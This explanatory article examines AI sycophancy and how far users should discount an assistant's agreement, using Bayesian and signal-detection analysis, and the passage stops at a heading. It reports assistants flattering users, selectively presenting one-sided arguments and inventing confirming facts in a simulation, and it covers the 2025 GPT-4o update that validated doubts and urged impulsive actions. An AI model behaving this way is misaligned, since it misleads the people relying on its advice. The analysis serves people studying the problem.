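# How Users Learn to Discount AI Agreement, and Whether They Discount It by the Right Amount

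## What does it mean to discount an AI's agreement?

To discount an AI's agreement is to give it less weight than it would get at face value. People have reason to do this because AI assistants often agree with their users whether or not the users are right. For example, someone who plans to open a café might paste the plan into a chat assistant and ask for an opinion. The assistant calls the plan solid and praises the choice of street. This praise is useful evidence only if the assistant would have objected to a bad plan. The owner has seen only one reply and has to guess whether it would have.

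Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users regardless of whether they are right. Agreement is not always sycophantic, since a user's café plan, for example, may really be good. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement", where a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

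Beyond that core, the word "sycophancy" is used loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to giving in on facts, endorsing opinions, praising the user's abilities, and subtler behaviour such as leaving a mistaken premise uncorrected. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about whether a soft tone or gentle feedback counts. Test results also vary with the kind of sycophancy measured. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of giving way to factual objections, and as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of personal advice.

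### Why models agree too much

The usual explanation for an AI's tendency to agree with users is a late stage of training, in which people compare pairs of a model's replies and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the model to produce more replies like the ones people picked. A rater who cannot check a claim can still tell which reply is more pleasant. If raters favour replies that side with the user, the training rewards agreement even when the user has the facts wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) describe this explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* but argue that it puts too much weight on approval.

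In a study from autumn 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large collections of human preferences and found only a weak preference for validation. In the collection with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. The two shares were nearly equal in the collection with the weakest effect. Much of this preference was for validating claims that deserved agreement. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preference depended on who was rating. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the validating reply by 23.4 points, while annotators whom another project recruited across five countries leaned slightly against it.

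Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before the preference stage. That stage raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Shapira and colleagues tested frontier models and, in one condition, told them that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief distorted the models' answers about as much as it did without their being told this. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to claims in the prompt generally, including the user's.

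The dispute changes little for the café owner. On either account, the AI's reply depends partly on what the owner has already said, so it is not a fully independent check on the plan.

### How often it happens

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the best figure for sycophancy in ordinary use. Anthropic collected about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its assistant Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, and it rose from 9% to 18% when the user pushed back. The classifier was another Claude model, so these figures depend on how that model identifies sycophancy.

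Models differ in how often they are sycophantic in tests built to provoke it. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, records the most severe grade of sycophancy in 81 of 390 samples for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50 of 390 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 of 390 for GPT-6 Astra and 31 of 386 for Claude Fable 5.1.

A low sycophancy score does not guarantee good judgement. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions together with a user's suggested answer, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time, but Opus 5 still only 27%. Some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy is reluctance to change an answer at all. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5 (the safety report that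 accompanies the model) describes a related side effect. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version, but its replies were excessively discouraging slightly more often. The September card for Anthropic's newest models, *System Card* (2026), reports a further fall in sycophancy. Its scores come from simulated scenarios and are used to compare models, so users cannot infer a real-world rate from them.

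A chatbot can also give undeserved agreement without saying anything false, by selecting which arguments it presents. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people discuss 30 kinds of decision with a chatbot after saying which way they leaned. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found a similar level of slant on average, with no trend over time.

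The user's wording also changes the rate. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about choices with two defensible options, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the sentence with "right?" had the opposite effect in many newer models, which agreed less than when asked a neutral question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a stored profile of the user just before the question added about 7 points of inappropriate agreement across 14 models. Two people with the same café plan and the same assistant can therefore get different amounts of empty praise.

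### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem became widely known when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

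In its longer account, OpenAI attributes the failure to a combination of changes. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

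Trial users liked the version that served them worse, so judging an assistant by how its replies feel can mislead. A sensible level of distrust can also quickly go out of date. A user who had learned over months how far to trust ChatGPT would have trusted it too much that weekend, and someone who first learned to distrust it then would, by Wednesday, have been applying that distrust to a different model with the same name.

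### Calibrated and blanket discounting

Calibrated discounting means discounting each kind of reply exactly as much as its reliability warrants. A café owner who knows that the assistant praises most plans would give little weight to "this is a solid plan" but would take "the rent is too high for this street" seriously, because sycophancy does not produce replies that go against the user's wishes. The likelihood ratio measures a reply's reliability formally by comparing how probable the reply is if the plan is good with how probable it is if the plan is bad.

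Blanket discounting means giving less weight to everything the AI produces, whether it agrees or disagrees and whether it is right or wrong. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I’m Wrong*, an essay from August 2026, describes a frequent user's growing unease as a model accepted premise after premise, and their relief when it rejected one. The essay warns that sceptical users of an overly agreeable model come to "discount everything it says because its agreement carries no information". That reason applies only to the model's agreement, so an owner who also distrusts the remark about the rent loses the most useful part of the conversation.

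To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the advice was correct as well as whether the person followed it. That gives four outcomes:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Warranted reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Overreliance | Warranted rejection |

Suppose a user gets advice on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the advice is correct on 70 of them. At first the user follows 90% of the advice, whether or not it is correct. They follow 63 correct pieces and reject 3 incorrect ones, so they get 66 questions right. Then the user reads about sycophancy and follows only 60% of the advice, again whether or not it is correct. Overreliance (following incorrect advice) falls from 27 cases to 18, and a study that measured only this would show an improvement. But underreliance (rejecting correct advice) rises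 from 7 cases to 28, and the user gets only 54 questions right. If the user had still followed the 63 correct pieces but only 9 incorrect ones, they would have gotten 84 right.

The drop from 90% to 60% is a change in response bias, a person's general readiness to accept advice. Only the last case involves better sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Researchers cannot distinguish the two changes in a study that gives people only wrong advice, because every rejection counts as a success.

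### Measuring how far advice moves someone

People often adopt advice in part, and when the answer is a number, researchers can measure how large a part. Weight on advice is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the whole distance between the two:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the café owner expects 200 customers a day, the assistant estimates 120, and the owner settles on 180. The owner has moved 20 of the 80 customers between the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the owner had ignored the advice and 1 if the owner had adopted it outright.

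Sycophancy complicates this measure because it can shrink the correction without changing the weight. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes work at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that separates verbal sycophancy, meaning flattery and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, where the model shifts its answer towards the user's belief. If the assistant saw the owner's estimate of 200 first and moved its own from 120 to 160, an owner who gave it the same weight of 0.25 would end at 190 instead of 180, which is half the correction.

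The formula doesn't work when the assistant fully agrees. If the assistant also answers 200, the distance between the two estimates is zero, and the formula requires dividing by that distance. The owner's estimate doesn't change, but the owner may now be 90% sure of it instead of 60%. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of agreement on people's confidence or on what they do next.

### Trust, belief and choice

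Many studies ask people how trustworthy or objective they find an AI. The answers measure stated trust, which is separate from the AI's influence on what people believe and what they choose. The café owner might call the assistant a flatterer but still feel surer of the plan, and then decide not to sign the lease.

Experiments have distinguished the effect of an AI's agreement on people's view of the AI from its effect on their opinions about the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but left their attitudes towards the cars largely the same. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rathje and colleagues separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot and think well of it, while the one-sided facts mainly made their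 attitudes more extreme. A user watching for gushing praise could therefore miss the one-sided facts, which do more to change opinions.

Stated intentions are even further from conduct. Cheng and colleagues, in a study in *Science*, measured among other things how willing people said they were to repair a quarrel, but did not observe whether they did. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded actual decisions and found that the slant of the advice was a poor guide to its effect. Their chatbot mostly argued for whatever each person already favoured, yet people who had started out leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who decided without it.

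## How far should a rational user discount AI agreement?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how far a rational user should discount AI agreement. It requires three figures: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how often the AI agrees with true claims, and how often it agrees with false ones.

### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. When a reply arrives, the user multiplies the odds by the reply's likelihood ratio:

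odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

Suppose the café owner thinks the plan has a 60% chance of making money. An honest assistant, one that gives its own assessment whatever the owner hopes to hear, would approve 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Its approval is then 4.5 times as probable for a good plan as for a bad one, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75, a probability of 87%.

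Now suppose that the assistant agrees automatically half the time and gives its honest assessment the other half, a sycophancy rate (π) of 0.5. It approves 95% of good plans: the half that get an automatic reply, plus 90% of the rest. By the same reckoning it approves 60% of bad plans. For an AI that honestly agrees with a share *a* of true claims and a share *b* of false ones, the general formula is:

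likelihood ratio of agreement = [π + (1 − π)a] ÷ [π + (1 − π)b]

With the café figures, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.58, so the owner's confidence in the plan should rise only to 70%. If the owner took the praise at face value, it would rise to 87%.

Even uncommon sycophancy has this effect. If one reply in ten is automatic approval, the ratio drops to 3.25. Honest approval is strong evidence mainly because an honest AI seldom approves a bad plan. Making one reply in ten automatic raises the approval rate for bad plans from 20% to 28% and barely changes the rate for good ones.

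### What disagreement is worth

An automatic reply never contains an objection, so every objection comes from the honest share of replies. An honest assistant objects to 10% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Sycophancy reduces both rates by the same factor, 1 − π, which cancels:

likelihood ratio of disagreement = [(1 − π) × 0.1] ÷ [(1 − π) × 0.8] = 0.125

An objection should therefore lower the owner's confidence from 60% to 16%, whether the assistant flatters a tenth of the time or nine-tenths. Sycophancy makes objections rarer but doesn't change how strong they are as evidence. The ratio is undefined only at π = 1, where the assistant never objects.

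| Sycophancy rate (π) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | How often the AI disagrees | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 87% | 38% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 83% | 34% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 78% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 70% | 19% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 1.22 | 65% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 62% | 4% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60% | never | – |

The user should therefore give agreement less weight the more sycophantic the AI is, but always give disagreement its full weight. Blanket discounting gives disagreement too little weight. To bring the likelihood ratio of agreement down from 4.5 to 1.58, the owner has to keep about 31% of its weight, on the logarithmic scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up. The same cut changes an objection's ratio from 0.125 to 0.53, which leaves the owner 44% confident in the plan when the odds against it are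 more than five to one.

An owner who ignores the assistant and backs every plan that starts at 60% will be right 60% of the time. Consulting the half-sycophantic assistant and discounting correctly raises this to 73%, and consulting an honest assistant raises it to 86%. Sycophancy therefore cuts the possible gain in accuracy from 26 percentage points to 13, and an owner who stops listening loses the remaining 13.

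Someone who takes the half-sycophantic assistant at face value also scores 73%, because 87% and 70% both lead to the answer "yes". Discounting helps when one mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose signing the lease earns the owner €10,000 if the plan is good and loses €40,000 if it is bad, so signing makes sense only if the plan has more than an 80% chance of being good. An owner who takes the assistant's praise at face value signs, expecting to gain about €3,500 on average, but loses about €4,800 on average. An owner who discounts to 70% does not sign. An experiment that scores only right and wrong answers could miss this difference.

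### When disagreement loses its value

This result assumes that the model never objects automatically, which could become false if a developer overcorrects for sycophancy. Suppose a model objects automatically to a fifth of all plans and otherwise answers honestly. It then objects to 28% of good plans and 84% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio of an objection weakens from 0.125 to 0.33, and an objection should lower the owner's confidence in the plan only to 33%. The likelihood ratio of its agreement stays at 4.5, because the model agrees only when it answers honestly. Users of such a model should therefore discount its objections but not its agreement. The slight rise in excessively discouraging replies from Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that this kind of overcorrection can happen.

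Disagreement can also be a way to please. A user who asks for brutal criticism of a plan has shown what they want to hear, and a sycophantic model may supply it regardless of the plan's merits. Parikh found that many newer models agree less after "right?", so some of their objections may likewise be reactions to the word.

The cancellation also requires the AI to be equally sycophantic about true and false claims. If the assistant agreed automatically with 30% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, perhaps because people defend their weaker plans harder, the ratio of an objection would be 0.29 and the owner's confidence should fall to 30%. An objection would still be much stronger evidence than praise, whose ratio would be 1.22. The user can keep the same method in all these cases, asking which replies the AI would have given anyway and discounting those.

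### Sensitivity and response bias

Researchers seldom know what likelihood ratios people have in mind, but they can count which advice people accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, turns those counts into separate measures of sensitivity and response bias. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of incorrect advice that they accept. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

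sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts incorrect advice as readily as correct advice, and higher values mean they tell the two apart better. The value of c is negative if they lean towards accepting advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

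Consider a user who accepts 90% of correct advice and 60% of incorrect advice, and two ways in which learning about sycophancy might change those rates:

| User | H | F | d′ | c | Right answers if 70% of advice is correct | Right answers if 50% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 75% | 65% |
| Warier | 70% | 31% | 1.02 | −0.01 | 70% | 70% |
| More discerning | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 84% | 80% |

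The warier user accepts half as much incorrect advice as before, but d′ has hardly changed, so only response bias has shifted. The added wariness lowers accuracy by five points when 70% of the advice is correct and raises it by five points when only half is correct. The more discerning user does better in both settings.

Jury instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt resemble a warning about AI. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that such instructions changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

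Response bias has a best level too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for people checking AI text for errors. Applied to advice, it means that a user should accept a piece of advice when their impression of it is more typical of correct than of incorrect advice by at least this factor:

threshold = (share incorrect ÷ share correct) × (stakes on incorrect advice ÷ stakes on correct advice)

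The stakes on each kind of advice are what the user gains by handling it properly plus what they lose by mishandling it. With 70% of advice correct and equal stakes, the best threshold is 0.43, which means a c of about −0.82 for a user with a d′ of 1.03. The user in the table's top row had almost exactly this c before becoming more cautious. If the stakes on incorrect advice were four times those on correct advice, the best c would be about 0.52, more cautious than any user in the table. In the terms of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, overreliance is a threshold set too low for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is one set too high.

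Knowing that an AI is sycophantic improves a user's sensitivity somewhat, because it gives the user a reason to trust objections more than praise. With the half-sycophantic assistant, praise is correct 70% of the time and objections 84%. An owner who knew nothing about cafés and relied only on objections would rely on 22% of the correct replies and 11% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.45. Any further improvement requires knowledge of the subject or checking.

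Most people's sensitivity to whether AI advice is correct appears to be low even without sycophancy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was correct 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person switched in 34% of cases where the AI was correct and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.43 and a bias against switching (c) of about 0.63. The advice in these tasks did not depend on what the person thought, so people had no sycophancy to correct for. They still leaned against the AI when it disagreed, even though sycophancy does not weaken disagreement as evidence.

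The remedy differed by task. For detecting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, simply accepting more of the AI's advice would have helped a great deal. For judging the tone of book reviews, people and the AI were about equally accurate. Berger and colleagues found that only a large increase in sensitivity would have let people do as well there as a better procedure, in which a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles disagreements. Their model assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them. That is reasonable for choices, but it leaves out the extra confidence that agreement can bring.

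Both measures assume that people's impressions of correct and incorrect advice follow two bell curves of equal width. Researchers cannot test this assumption from accept-or-reject answers alone. The formulas also fail when someone accepts all or none of either the correct or the incorrect advice, because z is then infinite. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to each count of accepted advice and 1 to each total.

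### A conversation with a sycophantic bot

In a conversation, the user's belief affects what they write, which affects the AI's reply, which affects their belief again. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop. They wanted to explain cases in which people came out of long chatbot conversations certain of outlandish beliefs. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule perfectly. In their example she wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

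1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts, such as the result of a study and a report of someone's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one of the facts to her, truthfully or not.
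4. The user revises her belief and starts the next round.

In the third step of each round, the bot uses a sycophantic strategy with probability π and an impartial one otherwise. Under the impartial strategy, it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic strategy, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent a result. The bot does not aim to steer her towards either belief over the whole conversation.

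A naive user assumes the bot is always impartial. She gives every report a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so she needs 12 more reports on one side than on the other to become 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever a user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

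Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. A chance run of misleading facts can produce one, but the calculated probability is below 1%. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and rose to 50% at π = 1, where the bot confirms whatever the user said first. A comparison bot that invented random facts, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level of π above zero. The difference comes from a feedback loop in which each confirmation makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion again.

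Limiting the sycophantic bot to true facts reduced the spirals but did not end them, because the bot could still choose which facts to present. In the simulation, when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, each fact has a 2/5 chance of supporting her, so an impartial bot presents a supporting fact in 40% of rounds. A bot that can choose between two true facts has at least one that supports her in 64% of rounds. A naive user treats these selected facts as a fair sample, so her belief shifts towards the falsehood.

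Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion algebraically. In their model, a user shares a hypothesis with a chatbot, which generates examples as if the hypothesis were true. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence becomes steadily more confident in the hypothesis. Across many such users, however, the share who hold each hypothesis stays the same, so they become more confident without becoming more accurate. The argument doesn't assume that users are vain or prone to wishful thinking.

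Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people on a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and an AI showed them another sequence. When the sequences came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When they came from ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% for a version the researchers had told to confirm each guess. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also inflated participants' confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic.

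With a version that chose sequences to contradict each guess, 14.1% of participants found the rule, less than half the rate for the random list. At least on this puzzle, evidence chosen to contradict the user's opinion was therefore much less useful than evidence chosen without regard to it.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

A user who has heard of sycophancy still doesn't know how often their own AI is sycophantic. They have to infer this from its replies, which changes how much evidence repeated agreement provides. Suppose the café owner's assistant is either always honest or always sycophantic, with equal probability. One approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.58, as before. A second approval, on a separate aspect of the plan, raises the combined ratio to 1.74. After that the ratio shrinks, because an honest assistant would sooner or later have objected to something, even in a good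 plan. Ten approvals in a row have a combined ratio of only 1.35 and should leave the owner 67% sure the plan is good, which is less sure than after one approval.

Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated user this kind of suspicion. The informed user knows both of the bot's strategies and first treats every value of π as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about π and about vaccines together. If the replies keep matching what she has just said, she raises her estimate of π and gives the reports less weight.

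On average this worked, and her estimate of π tracked the true value. With a very sycophantic bot she stayed near 50% on vaccines because she recognised that she had no reliable source, and with a mildly sycophantic one she tended to learn the truth. Spirals were much rarer than among naive users at every level of sycophancy, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. From 0.6 upwards they became less common again, because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. A moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous to the informed user because it is honest often enough to earn her trust.

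It is uncertain where real assistants fall on this scale. Chandra and colleagues put π at roughly 50 to 70%, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in the same tests showed sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but switched from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user disagreed in only 14.7%. Anthropic, using a classifier, found sycophancy in 9% of ordinary guidance conversations. These figures measure different things, and the lower ones are near the range where the informed user does not fully protect herself.

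A bot that sticks to true facts was harder for the informed user to handle than one that invents them. Spirals increased with π and were significantly above the impartial level from 0.2 upwards, and they did not decline as they did with heavy fabrication. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth leaves weaker statistical evidence, and the set-up supports this. A bot that fabricates at will can support the user's opinion in every round. One that only selects facts can support a false opinion in 64% of rounds and a true one in 84%, compared with 40% and 60% for an impartial bot. The user needs many more rounds to notice this smaller departure from impartiality.

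If she knew for certain that the bot always selected in her favour, she should again discount supporting facts and give opposing ones extra weight. A fact supporting "vaccines are dangerous" would have a ratio of 1.31 instead of the face value of 1.5. A fact against it would have a ratio of 2.25, because she would hear it only if both of the day's facts went against her.

The informed user's remaining risk is small in absolute terms, and Bayes' rule limits it. If she understands the bot correctly, she will be wrong in at most one in a hundred cases where she is 99% sure. If she also starts at even odds, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increases are sometimes slight but argue that they matter at scale, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's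 remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. For an individual, though, learning about sycophancy removes most of the danger in the simulation.

Economists had already shown that knowing about a slant does not cancel its effect. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty, and must report the results honestly. The prosecutor's best design implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A judge who knows all this still convicts 60% of defendants, because an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge's beliefs are correct on average, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation so that they reach this threshold as often as possible. When the investigation clears a defendant, the judge can be certain of innocence,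 much as an objection from a sycophantic AI is strong evidence. The comparison with chatbots is loose, because the prosecutor commits to a method in advance and cannot hide or distort its result.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why an adviser might echo opinions. When a firm has no objective measure of a worker's performance, it relies on a supervisor's judgement, which gives workers an incentive to conform to the supervisor's views. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that the boss can reward only closeness to the boss's own rough estimate, so workers put effort into guessing that estimate. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful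 reports, so incentives need not lead to conformity.

### What the simulation assumes

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to people in the reasoner's unusual position. The bot is her only source of information for 100 rounds. She cannot ask a doctor, look up the study or see how a decision turns out, and she states her opinion every round, although a suspicious user might withhold it. A real person who reasons less well but has other sources could easily end up closer to the truth.

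In other respects, her task in the simulation is easier than a real user's. She knows exactly how often facts point towards the truth and how each of the bot's strategies works, and π stays constant throughout the conversation. Users of real assistants know neither of these things, and the GPT-4o update showed that a model's sycophancy can change within days. The simulation's numbers are arbitrary, but Chandra and colleagues report that other values change the overall frequency of spirals and leave the pattern between conditions much the same.

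The informed user also has no desire to be told she is right. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds that desire and the user's existing biases to a mathematical model of the same problem. In that model, opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional, and can switch between them. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose real conversations with chatbots led them into delusions, and who continued them even after they suspected the chatbots of sycophancy. A purely rational model cannot show whether such people misjudged the evidence or preferred the agreement. In the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann recorded, slanted advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together, which suggests that at least some users judge the slant correctly.

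## Do people discount agreement from flatterers and biased advisers?

Psychologists were studying flattery and untrustworthy sources decades before chatbots existed. In most of their experiments, people recognise a doubtful source and think less of it, but they are less successful at removing its influence on their beliefs, self-image and choices.

### Articles from untrustworthy authors

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. They wrote a version of each article for either side and varied the name printed at the end. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others read the same text attributed to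 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse.

| | Trustworthy source | Untrustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers correct straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net share of opinions moved towards the article, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
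| Net share moved towards the article, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The net share is the percentage of opinions that moved towards the article minus the percentage that moved away. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, so they were still paying attention to authors they distrusted, but they accepted less of what those authors wrote. Four weeks later the difference in acceptance had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss found no significant change in how trustworthy the students thought the sources were, and concluded that the students no longer connected the claims with the people who had made them. Among students who had disagreed with an untrustworthy author, the share who could name the author fell from 93% to 55%.

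Sharing the author's view also affected students' judgments of the articles, about as much as the author's reputation did. Students thought that the facts justified the conclusion in 51% of cases when they already shared an untrustworthy author's view, and in 50% of cases when they did not share a trustworthy author's view.

The experiment had no group that read the articles without a named source, so the gap straight after reading could come from extra faith in Oppenheimer as well as from distrust of *Pravda*. In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of studies and also found that highly credible sources generally persuade people more, although credibility is a liability under some conditions.

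### Whether the discount wears off

In psychology, the sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that an army film had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Later attempts to reproduce the effect gave such mixed results that some reviewers in the 1970s recommended giving up on it.

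*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 datasets in which people had received a message along with a reason to doubt it. On average, agreement with these messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and a later one, typically two or three weeks afterwards. Agreement rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so the average rise isn't evidence that discounted messages become more persuasive over time. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which means that trusted sources usually lose their advantage.

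Discounted messages became more persuasive over time under certain conditions. Agreement rose by 0.25 standard deviations when people were able and motivated to think about the message and learned the reason for doubt only after receiving it. It did not rise when the warning came first. In one experiment in the review, Mazursky and Schul showed people a message promoting a new car, followed by a disclaimer. Agreement later rose by 0.59 among people who had imagined driving the car and written down their thoughts about the arguments. It fell by 0.26 among those who had read the message without these instructions, though the fall was within the margin of error.

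If this carries over to chatbots, it is riskier to learn that an assistant flatters people after consulting it than before. Suppose a café owner spends an evening working through a plan with an assistant and only later reads that it flatters people. By then, the owner has already imagined a full café and thought about the arguments for the street. A month later, the owner may remember that the street gets plenty of foot traffic but forget that the assistant was the only source for this.

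Reminding people of the source may restore the discount. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which Kumkale and Albarracín include, agreement with an untrustworthy speaker rose by 0.11 when nobody mentioned the speaker again. It fell by 0.21 when the researchers reminded people of the speaker just before asking for their opinions. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Across the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the reason for doubt, agreement grew more where fewer people remembered it.

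The review also found that people did not fully discount a message they had reason to doubt, even immediately after receiving it. They were still 0.19 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had never received it. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a good argument is good whoever makes it. Praise usually offers no argument that the recipient could check, so experiments on flattery show more clearly whether people discount enough.

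### Insincere praise from a shop

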